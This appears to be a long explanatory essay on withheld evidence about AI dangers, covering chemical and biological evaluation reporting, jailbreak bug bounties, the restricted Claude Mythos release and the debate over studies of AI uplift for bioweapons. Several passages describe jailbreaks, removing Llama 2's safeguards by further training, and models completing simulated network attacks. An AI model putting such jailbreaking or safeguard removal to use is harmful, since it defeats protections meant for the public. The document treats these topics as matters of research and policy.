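Under STREAM, developers can publish a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out. The sample version hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows the kind of answer required, the rough length of the hidden parts and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Developers can also omit details that they cannot safely publish, without losing points. They must confirm in the model report that they gave the omitted information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide an *attestation*, a statement about the withheld evidence.

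This rule improves on letting companies declare a detail too dangerous to publish, because somebody outside the company has to look at it. But McCaslin and colleagues require only that an attestation be "relevant" to the missing information. An institute could write that it had received a file, or that it had studied the file and agreed with the company's conclusion, which are very different assurances. The rule also covers proprietary methods, and the developer decides what is sensitive and who sees it. IBBIS, by contrast, considers requests from any researcher who wants the withheld data on DNA screening.

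### Three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in the spring and early summer of 2025, before STREAM existed. Some of STREAM's 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic grading, so the comparison covered 23 items.

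Of the 23 items, 16 had been at least partly met by at least one of the three companies, and eight had been fully met by at least one. These totals combine the companies' best results, and each company did worse on any single test. Anthropic at least partly met at most 11 of 23 items for a test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 items for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

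Some of the missing information changed what the results meant. Google DeepMind's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but didn't compare it with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

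OpenAI reported that o3 did no better than its predecessor, o1, on a test of practical virology. Both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later tried both models on a harder format that asks for all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably hit a ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how the format might affect the result. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have cited it.

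Fear of misuse doesn't explain these gaps very well. The human scores that Google DeepMind left out came from published papers, and a terrorist gains nothing from knowing that a multiple-choice test was too easy. McCaslin and colleagues mention a more ordinary cause, the severe time pressure companies face when writing these reports before a launch.

None of the three companies met the remaining seven items, one of which was to give an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for facts or planning. The companies may have worried that examples would help attackers, or would spoil the test by leaking into future models' training data. But a single example reveals little of a test, and OpenAI evidently knew how to share one safely, since it had published a partly redacted question in 2024.

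No company stated concretely which results would have led it to rate its model as more dangerous. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how they added up to an overall verdict. A company might reasonably weigh all the evidence together without a fixed formula, because the science is young. But it could still say in advance what sort of evidence would alarm it, and that seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

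None of the companies gave full details of how they had drawn out their models' abilities. This omission is easier to defend, because such details might help attackers as well as competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they can and give the rest to an outside party, who can confirm that the testers followed good practice.

The three people who made this comparison had all helped write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own idea of a good report. But two of them usually marked each test separately before all three discussed the differences, and they invited the companies to object. They chose companies that already published more than most, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

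#### Reporting since then

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and asked others to repeat the exercise with newer ones. Later projects have mostly had a different scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the tests that eight developers had run, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to its entry for Anthropic, for example, the company ran its final tests on the version it released but did not test for chemical risks. A company can safely disclose facts like these. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system for monitoring public reports of all kinds of AI tests, with a permissive standard instead of a strict checklist.

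Companies still publish their overall verdicts, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.8 needed safeguards because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but judged it to be below the threshold for helping experts with new ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but above the level that triggers an alert. An attacker learns very little from these verdicts, but readers can't check them without the underlying evidence.

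Outside testers have begun to supply some of that evidence. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, and published its own account. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio says in its statement of principles that it has released such reports independently of developers and plans to do so again when transparency requires it. These reports go further than an attestation because they give readers results. But SecureBio still needed OpenAI's permission to test the model before release, and it had only a week to look for everything that might go wrong.

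### Confidentiality in bug bounties

A *bug bounty* is a reward that a company pays to people who find flaws in its products. For AI safeguards, the flaw is usually a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to give answers the safeguards should block. Companies most want to hear about universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions. If one became public, anyone could use it until the company fixed it, so there is a strong case for secrecy at first, but the companies' terms require much more secrecy than that.

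OpenAI's public safety bounty does not cover jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the company handles some of them through private campaigns on particular harms, including biological ones. One campaign, opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first vetted applicant who found a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. The company had used the same clause the previous summer (OpenAI, 2025). In July 2026 it turned the campaign into a permanent private programme, doubled the reward and kept the agreement (OpenAI, 2026).

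Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 and lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's express permission, they may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or information about the models and safeguards they tested. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

These terms lack the deadline that coordinated disclosure relies on. Even the Frontier Model Forum's brief allows for wider sharing after a repair or a fixed period. There is some reason for caution even after a repair, because an old jailbreak may suggest to attackers how to make a new one, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw completely. That would justify hiding the method, but not stopping a participant from saying that she found a serious jailbreak in May and that the company took three months to fix it.

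The agreements also make it harder to judge the bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or why, so nobody outside can tell whether it rejects valid ones to save money. It adds that the GPT-5.5 biological bounty covered only one application, Codex Desktop. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won, readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards were strong, the rules were narrow or few people had tried. Participants would know more, but they would need permission to share what they knew. Researchers who want to be free to publish can stay out of the programme, but they give up the reward and, in Anthropic's case, free access to a model set up for this kind of testing.

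### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to the participants in Project Glasswing, a group of security researchers and companies, including Amazon Web Services, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. It also published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the general public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

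This was a kind of coordinated disclosure, applied to a tool that finds flaws instead of to a single flaw. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, software is also the field where defenders can make the best use of a head start. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted the argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

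Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, as others had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. They had trouble checking because the most direct evidence was the flaws themselves, which Anthropic could not safely describe until they were repaired. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual rule of disclosing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. It acknowledged that its disclosures would therefore lag behind what its models could do. Outsiders had to trust much of what Anthropic said in April, but they could expect to see more of the evidence by the summer. No such disclosure date applies to people who find flaws in Anthropic's own safeguards through its bounty.

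The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's account was not the only one available. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden item. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

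The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, concluded that it was too early to tell, while Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the same tests as support for Anthropic. These views differ less than they seem to, because AISI confirmed part of what Anthropic had claimed, that the model was better at attacking computers than its predecessors, but did not confirm that releasing it would have been a disaster.

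AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation in three of ten, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company-network attack could easily be luck, but solving the second simulation is better evidence of progress. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's abilities in this area were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

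The sceptics' best argument is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports this argument in its review of the public evidence on Mythos. It suggests that the worst predictions were wrong, at least in the short term. But attacks can take months to come to light, as Bilge and Dumitras found, and defenders may have used the time to repair the most dangerous flaws.

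If GPT-5.5 was as capable, it also cut short the head start that Anthropic had given defenders. The restriction's benefit then depends on how many flaws the Glasswing participants fixed before attackers had a comparable tool, and outsiders can estimate that number only as details of the flaws become public.

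## Can outsiders judge a danger when the evidence is withheld?

An honest expert who withholds evidence may still have misread it, and people who haven't seen it can't point out the mistake. In one online discussion of threats to humanity, a writer claimed that biological risks could wipe people out before highly advanced AI arrived, but added that proving this would mean presenting information that some might consider hazardous. A reader asked how anyone could assess such a statement, since people could defend almost any claim that way. The writer replied that the proof was in a draft article, that some biologists and other researchers had already agreed it wasn't hazardous, and offered the reader a copy.

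Asking worked in that case. More often the evidence stays private, and outsiders must decide how much to trust a conclusion they can't check. This is hard even when everyone is sincere, as a 2023 dispute over AI and bioterrorism showed.

### Where the footnotes led

The dispute began with a policy paper on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and alter them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first, partly because they might help with biological weapons. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn then checked what each of the paper's citations on biological risk showed.

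1a3orn applied two tests: AI has to supply information that people couldn't easily get from textbooks or the internet, and the lack of that information has to be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacle is something else, such as the refined uranium needed for an atomic bomb, governments can control that instead of the information.

In 1a3orn's view, none of the published research passed even the first test. Some citations were only background on what AI could do in chemistry. An overview essay listed ways AI might help an attacker but called the risks largely speculative. In the one experiment, Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked groups of students without graduate training in science to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave alarming answers, but no group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't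 show what the chatbots had added. Several other policy documents and the overview essay also cited this experiment, so a reader who counted footnotes would have overestimated the evidence.

The rest of the support came from Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. It reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the company's model, and that the model could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level knowledge. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who already had the internet. It thought the effect was small at the time but likely to become large within two or three years. 1a3orn accepted this as some evidence. But readers couldn't tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet for comparison. Anthropic had warned that information from this kind of testing was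 likely to be sensitive.

1a3orn's best point is that, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, nothing in the chain of citations could have shown that AI adds no danger. An experiment without a comparison group looks alarming whether or not AI adds anything. 1a3orn argues that if modern search engines hadn't been invented until 2020, researchers could have run the same exercise with a search engine and called for restrictions on search.

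The critique also went too far in places. 1a3orn described the policy paper as an argument for a ban, but commenters pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they were not claiming that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted giving too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but maintained that the paper used distant risks to support action soon. 1a3orn also noted that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had supported much of the cited work, and suggested that it might have got the conclusion it paid for. But Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that employed a researcher whom 1a3orn cited for the opposite view.

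1a3orn acknowledged that the problem can be explained without assuming bad faith. A worried funder pays for an experiment, the researchers leave out a control group, and policy writers cite the tentative result with more confidence than it deserves.

### What the SecureBio author conceded

While 1a3orn was writing, a team mostly from SecureBio and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a second experiment. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Further training had removed the safeguards from one version. The participants, who could also search the web, pretended to be terrorists seeking the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The team had privately written a checklist of the key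 information such a person would need, and marked their conversations against it. No participant found everything on the list, though one came very close.

The paper left out the contents of the checklist and the detailed conversations. Readers with "legitimate interests" could ask the corresponding author for more of the conversations, and the team would consider each request separately.

1a3orn again objected that the study had no control group. One of the paper's authors, who posted as "a g" and did not speak for the whole team, accepted much of the criticism. The author agreed that a group using only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". The author also agreed that the paper did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts,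 and that the team had explained part of its reasoning poorly.

The author rejected the idea that AI adds little because the information is already public. People use AI as a cheap tutor that explains difficult material and answers follow-up questions, which journal articles can't do. The author asked whether people who are confident that AI won't help with weapons would also bet that it will have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. The same skills serve both purposes, so anyone who expects AI to speed up cures should also expect it to help attackers.

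1a3orn replied that a tutor who explains ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to a terrorist as one who explains weapons. Most laboratory questions look innocent, so an attacker could also ask a company's closed model. If that is right, keeping the weights private protects people less than it seems to. The author thought companies could address much of the risk by checking customers' identities and blocking answers about manipulating the most dangerous viruses. Anyone could join this part of the argument because it didn't depend on secrets.

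Secrecy mattered more when another commenter asked whether manufacturing, rather than knowledge, was the real obstacle. The author mentioned community laboratories and companies' inconsistent screening of DNA orders, then declined to elaborate because of information hazards. The author sympathised with frustrated readers, but thought it bad practice to explain on a public forum why doing harm might be easier than people think. This left readers who doubted the answer with no way to pursue it.

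Withholding the details did help the critics in one way. Because the paper left out most of the steps, the team could still recruit a control group without AI that had not read the answers, and the author said the team was discussing this. If some of the answers had leaked, the control group would have done better, making AI look less useful and the result less alarming.

*Public Weights?*, a personal post by a SecureBio employee, helps explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. It separates two claims made from the experiment. According to the post, the experiment showed fairly well that people can easily remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights. It did not show that current models already helped people obtain a dangerous virus, and the employee wanted a control group without AI to test that claim. The employee guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse,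 but a prediction market gave this only a 17% chance. One more experiment could have supplied the result.

### Laws based on secret evidence

In the same discussion, a SecureBio employee argued that 1a3orn had overlooked why biosecurity researchers believe what they do. The employee said these researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share, so their published papers contain only part of what convinced them. But the employee granted that someone who has misread a secret example "is still wrong".

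1a3orn answered that if an organisation wants laws passed on the basis of secret information, everything it does make public must be beyond reproach. 1a3orn said it should state its model of the risk, explain what evidence would count against it, and invite critics it trusts to work on joint studies, paying them for their time. The SecureBio employee liked these suggestions but doubted that such laws were extraordinary, since governments often rely on information from intelligence agencies when they legislate on spying or nuclear secrets. Another commenter replied by citing the false intelligence claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

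The comparison with intelligence agencies is only partly reassuring. Legislators can sometimes question an agency in private, but readers usually can't question a small research group that way. The employee's better point was that only one step in SecureBio's argument depended on hazardous information, namely the claim that AI without safeguards would soon give attackers real help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anyone can test or dispute the claims that safeguards are easy to remove and that liability would make companies more careful. The employee thought researchers could make reasonably safe progress even on the hazardous step by running more thorough tests.

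Researchers have since run such tests. Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a company study in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. It also warns that earlier studies, which mostly found little or no effect, were small and quickly went out of date.

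This evidence supports 1a3orn's view of what people knew in 2023 and SecureBio's view of where AI was heading, at least for written work. It also weakens one possible defence of the 2023 experiments, that a fear of information hazards forced them to leave out a control group. The later studies included control groups without giving away any instructions.

### Deference within biosecurity

Secrecy can mislead people inside a field as well as those outside it. A member of the biosecurity community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, has complained that caution about information hazards leads junior researchers to defer to senior ones, adopting their conclusions without learning the reasons. Senior researchers are short of time, disagree about what is hazardous, and can't easily correct a junior colleague without revealing more.

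One researcher who commented on the complaint described a "gospel" of approved ideas. Newcomers ask each other whether they will work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and seldom look for other defences. The complaint contrasts this with AI safety research, where people argue about the threats in public and a newcomer can read both sides.

Advocates have the same trouble when they propose policies. The complaint's example is a stockpile of powered respirators. Enough for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year. A government would reasonably ask what threat justifies this and why cheaper masks would not do. A full answer would require describing unusually dangerous pathogens, but advocates who withhold it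 look as if they have no evidence. A sympathetic professor reportedly couldn't understand how biosecurity researchers expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

These are anecdotes, many from anonymous colleagues, and they don't show how common deference is. But deference among experts would matter a good deal to an outsider who has only their word. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real. Experts who have seen the evidence call it real 90% of the time when it is, and 30% of the time when it isn't. If one expert calls it real, she should raise her estimate to 43%. If three experts reach that view independently, she should raise it to 87%. But if two of them are only repeating what the first told them, she should stay at 43%. Secrecy makes it hard for her to tell whether the experts reached their views independently, and the experts may not know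 either.

Another biosecurity researcher has argued that most people don't need the details. In this view, the few who make large decisions can hear them in private, while everyone else can choose which problems to work on using safer, more general information. That would work for an official deciding whether to buy respirators. It would be less useful to a junior researcher who needs to know why her seniors chose respirators, and it wouldn't help taxpayers who want to check the official's decision.

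#### Other reasons for silence

In reply to the complaint, the head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, agreed that information hazards were a very hard problem but thought they explained only part of the field's lack of openness. The grantmaker also cited the time it takes to write things up, the effect openness might have on relations with potential donors, and public relations. The grantmaker said that Effective Giving could be much more open just by dealing with these other obstacles, and hoped that researchers would discuss safer subjects more, such as how best to maintain the international norm against biological weapons.

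The admission is more believable because someone in that position gains little by making it. It is still one person's impression, and the grantmaker claimed to speak only for Effective Giving. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessments of AI companies, reaches a similar judgement about those companies. It accepts that information hazards can justify leaving some things out of public documents, but says they fall far short of explaining all the current gaps.

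Outsiders can seldom tell why evidence was withheld. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections on one of its models, opens with a notice that the public version omits sensitive content, such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. A reader who assumes that everything omitted is dangerous will overestimate both the danger and how much the company knows about it.

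### Research that nobody may do

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Governments classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. Some testers give few details of their results, or don't report them at all because they are sensitive. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that evidence about malicious groups and the technical obstacles they face also stays confidential, and that policymakers would have to decide with incomplete information.

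Withheld results and experiments that nobody has run leave the same gap in the public record, but an outsider should treat them differently. If a government has classified a study, its officials have evidence the public lacks, which may justify their confidence. If the law has prevented the study, officials are extrapolating, just as outsiders are. An official who says "I can't discuss that" may be in either position.

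Researchers partly avoid the legal problem by using *benign proxy tasks*, harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones. They might test whether AI helps people make a medicine or grow low-risk bacteria. Hong and colleagues' trial used this approach. A proxy also reduces the need for secrecy, because researchers can usually describe a harmless procedure in full and let critics examine it.

It is hard to draw conclusions about the weapon from the proxy. Volunteers with legal supplies may make an attack look easier than it is, but they can also quit whenever they like, which may make it look harder, since a determined group might persist for years. Critics can weigh these differences in public, but to judge whether the technical steps match, they need to know the dangerous procedure, which the proxy was used to avoid discussing.

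### Conclusion, method and dangerous detail

An outsider who doubts a claim of danger may need the conclusion, the method behind it or the dangerous detail. Researchers can usually release these separately, though people often talk about releasing or withholding "the evidence" as a whole. The published account of the SecureBio experiment, for example, includes some of each.

| What an outsider may need | What it was in the experiment | What the team published |
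|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Releasing the weights of more capable models will help people obtain dangerous viruses | All of it |
| Method | 17 people, two versions of one model, a time limit and a checklist for marking | Most of it, without the contents of the checklist |
| Dangerous detail | The steps on the checklist and the full conversations | A few selected extracts, with more on request |

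1a3orn's main objection was that the study had no group without AI. Anyone could see this from the method, and could understand why it mattered without knowing how to obtain a virus. The author accepted the objection, so outside criticism worked despite the secrecy. 1a3orn made a second criticism in the same way. Gopal and colleagues had trained the unprotected model on virology papers, and wrote in a revised version of their paper that this had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn noticed that the revision included no comparison to support that claim.

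The method could not show whether the checklist was any good. Suppose it had ten items and the best participant found nine. That person nearly succeeded if the items were about equally hard, but was far from succeeding if the missing one takes years of practice to master. "Very close" could describe either case. A critic would have to see the items to know which, and the team couldn't name the hardest one in public without telling attackers what to work on.

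1a3orn's two tests differ in how much can safely be published. Researchers can use a control group to test whether AI adds anything beyond what the internet provides, and they can publish the comparison without the answers. Testing whether information is the main obstacle to an attack requires working out which step is hardest, and that is often the most sensitive fact of all. The SecureBio paper's author became guarded on this point.

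Outsiders can therefore expect companies and researchers to show more of their method than they sometimes do. Anthropic could have said in its 2023 post how many experts took part and whether anybody tried the same tasks without AI, and neither fact would have helped a terrorist. The company disclosed more in March 2025, when *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reported a small controlled study in which novices with AI did somewhat better than those without it, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The STREAM standard described earlier calls for companies to disclose many facts of this kind.

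The separation is harder to make when the method is sensitive, as with techniques for getting more out of a model. It can be impossible for an idea hazard, because critics can hardly dispute the idea without stating it. Critics can still check how often the person giving the warning has been right before, or look for someone independent who has heard the idea and is free to disagree.

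## How can a claim of danger be used to silence criticism?

A claim of danger can end a line of questioning whether or not the danger is real. One researcher behind the SecureBio experiment declined to explain in public why making a virus might be easier than people think. Readers had some reason to trust that answer, because the researcher had just conceded several other points, but someone with no good reply could have said the same thing.

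An AI alignment researcher, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, made this argument at length in a 2023 essay. The researcher entered the field believing in secrecy about dangerous ideas but, after seeing how it worked in practice, came to think people should use it only in exceptional cases. Most of the essay assumes that everyone involved is honest.

### Why people claim too many hazards

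The essay first argues that people can make themselves look good by calling their ideas too dangerous to share. Someone who does this implies that she has had a powerful idea and is responsible enough to keep quiet about it. If she is wrong, she loses nothing, because nobody sees the idea. The essay compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset, so the price stays too high.

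Secrecy also makes honest people worse at judging their own ideas. In machine learning, many clever ideas fail when somebody tries them, and some that sounded stupid have worked very well. A researcher who fears her idea seldom tests it, because testing it would advance the technology she is worried about. She may not search the literature properly either, since that is tedious and she doesn't plan to use the idea. So she goes on believing she has found something dangerous and concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

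The essayist had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous. When they later revealed it, it had sometimes been in published papers for years, with mixed results. Failures are also hard to publish, so an idea that seems untried may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

This is plausible, but it rests on one person's memories, and the sample may be biased. People probably reveal less dangerous ideas more readily, so the essayist may not have heard the more dangerous ones.

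The essay also exaggerates when it says that claiming a hazard brings only rewards. A scientist who withholds a result gives up the credit for it, and OpenAI drew considerable criticism when it called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The incentives the essay describes are probably strongest in small communities that admire caution, and for people who could not have published their ideas anyway.

In an organisation, an employee with a possibly hazardous idea takes it to a manager, who decides how hazardous it is. Senior people see more of the restricted material and also decide what to restrict, so access becomes a sign of status. If the employee doubts one of their decisions, they can tell her, perhaps sincerely, that the reasons are too hazardous to share.

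The essay then considers people who are cynical rather than mistaken. A leader can avoid questions about a strange decision by hinting at a hazard that would justify it. She can forbid colleagues to discuss their projects, so that five people who have each noticed one worrying thing never notice the pattern. If one of them complains outside the organisation, she can threaten to dismiss that person under the secrecy rules. She can do all this without a real hazard, as long as people accept that they may not ask about it.

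One proposed solution is to let a small group of trusted insiders see and criticise everything. The essayist expects such a group to be overwhelmed with requests and doubts it would include the people with the best objections. Einstein did his early work as a patent clerk, and he could have contributed little if professors at a few universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. This objection is strong against locking away a whole field but weaker against withholding a handful of results, which a few well-chosen critics could reasonably review.

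### Four conditions for a claim about AI

The essay accepts that some ideas really are hazardous. If someone discovered how to train AI systems 100 times faster, for example, the essayist thinks she should generally not share it. For ideas that would increase what AI can do, the essay proposes that people should claim a hazard only if they have strong empirical evidence that the idea meets all of these conditions:

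1. It is a substantial advance, larger than that in the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real AI systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers don't already know about it.
4. It would make AI more capable without also helping to make it safe.

Anyone who wants to keep an idea secret should at least check whether researchers already know it, which takes little effort. Showing that the idea works at scale is much harder. A small laboratory may not be able to afford the computing power, and the test itself would advance the dangerous research and reveal it to more people. Read literally, the last condition would also stop people from claiming a hazard even if an idea helped safety only a little and capabilities a lot, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would compare the two effects.

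Someone who followed these rules would publish some ideas that were probably dangerous. The essayist accepts this because most such ideas don't work, and because safety researchers need to learn from one another at least as quickly as everyone else in AI does. That may be a reasonable risk if a mistake means that a competitor's model improves slightly sooner. The same rules would be terrible for pathogens, because nobody should have to show that a pathogen design works before keeping it secret.

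### Four forms of misuse

People can misuse a claim of danger for several purposes, and each looks much like an honest reason for secrecy.

| Misuse | What it achieves | The honest case it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding weak evidence | People accept a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | The evidence is strong, but it would also help attackers |
| Hiding error or wrongdoing | Nobody is held responsible | An account of what went wrong would reveal a flaw that nobody has repaired |
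| Protecting commercial advantage | Competitors have to do the work themselves | Competitors would use the method to build something dangerous |
| Treating criticism as the hazard | Critics stop talking | The criticism would lead frightened people to do something harmful |

A claim of danger can hide weak evidence even when the researcher sincerely believes in the danger. She may be relieved that nobody can ask to see her results. Hiding wrongdoing is usually more deliberate, and the next section looks at documented cases.

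An organisation that calls criticism hazardous is asking other people to be silent, which should be harder to justify than withholding its own evidence, mistakes or trade secrets. The critics may have worked from public information, in which case they have no secret to give away. They might still do harm by drawing attention to that information, but then the organisation has to explain what harm the attention would do.

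### Competition and safety in the GPT-4 report

A company can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same information. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware and computing power it had used, how it had assembled the training data, or how it had trained the model. It cited both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models.

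OpenAI admitted the commercial reason, so the safety reason wasn't strictly a pretext. But it gave both reasons for the whole list of withheld details. Details of the training method might well help somebody build a dangerous model. The number of computer chips would be useful to a competitor, but it is less obvious how a criminal would use it. Readers couldn't tell which details OpenAI would have published if it had had no competitors.

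The commercial and safety reasons for keeping details of GPT-4 secret may be hard to separate even in principle. If competitors could copy GPT-4 easily, they might hurry to release their own versions with less testing, so protecting OpenAI's lead could also make people safer. This argument is coherent, but a company could use it to justify keeping every valuable fact secret, because anything that helps a competitor might speed up the race.

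The silence also made the published results harder to criticise. A model can do well on an exam because it saw the questions during training. OpenAI said its model had seen a minority of the exam problems, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. This was good practice, but outsiders who couldn't see the training data had to trust that OpenAI had found all the problems the model had seen. Withholding the data protected OpenAI from an outside check, though nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld it for that reason.

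OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was a sensible idea because outsiders would have examined the two reasons for withholding the details separately. However, OpenAI didn't say who these parties would be or when it would share the details, and it could ignore their advice.

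### When the criticism is called a hazard

In early March 2020, as COVID-19 spread in the United States, LessWrong users Elizabeth and jimrandomh posted *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*. It listed statements by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, that they considered misleading. At the end of February, for example, the CDC was still reporting that the virus was not spreading within American communities. But for most of that month it had tested only people who had been to China or in close contact with a confirmed case, so it could hardly have detected such spread.

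The CDC also didn't recommend masks for healthy people. The two writers guessed that it wanted to save masks for medical staff and accepted that this might be the best use of them. But they objected that the agency was putting the outcome it wanted ahead of telling people the literal truth.

David Manheim, who had worked on pandemic preparedness, called the post an information hazard. He argued that it could easily lead to many more deaths, that the writers should have asked someone with relevant expertise before publishing, and that the site should take it down. Another user pointed out that the CDC, whatever its mistakes, was more reliable than many of the other sources people were listening to. In the 2009 flu pandemic, many people had said they would want a vaccine and then refused it because of unfounded fears. If people stopped trusting the CDC, they might also refuse a coronavirus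 vaccine. This argument was serious and didn't depend on the CDC being right about masks.

In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Pace (2020), an administrator of the site, explained why he disagreed. He would remove a rough design for a pathogen that could kill millions, or a description of a weakness that enemies could currently attack. He thought criticism of a government agency was very different. People had to decide how far to rely on the CDC's advice, and his household was working out whether it was safe to go to the grocery store. He also argued that governments reform agencies most readily during a crisis, so it was better to point out failures immediately than in a history book ten years later. He did not feel that he owed an institution silence if honest discussion threatened its power.

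Pace considered that the post might spread widely and persuade people that the CDC was incompetent, and that they might then ignore a quarantine and die. He took this risk seriously but compared the post to the early work of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell's criticism could have cost life-saving charities donations, but he thought GiveWell had saved far more lives by directing donors to better ones.

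Pace's argument is weaker where he stresses that the post couldn't cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its future. Many smaller harms also justify withholding information, such as the risk to a witness whose address becomes public. Pace at first wrote that he would take down advice on escaping a quarantine, but he later added that he was less sure, since people often break quarantine because they distrust the government. If so, it is hard to ban the advice without also banning some criticism of the government.

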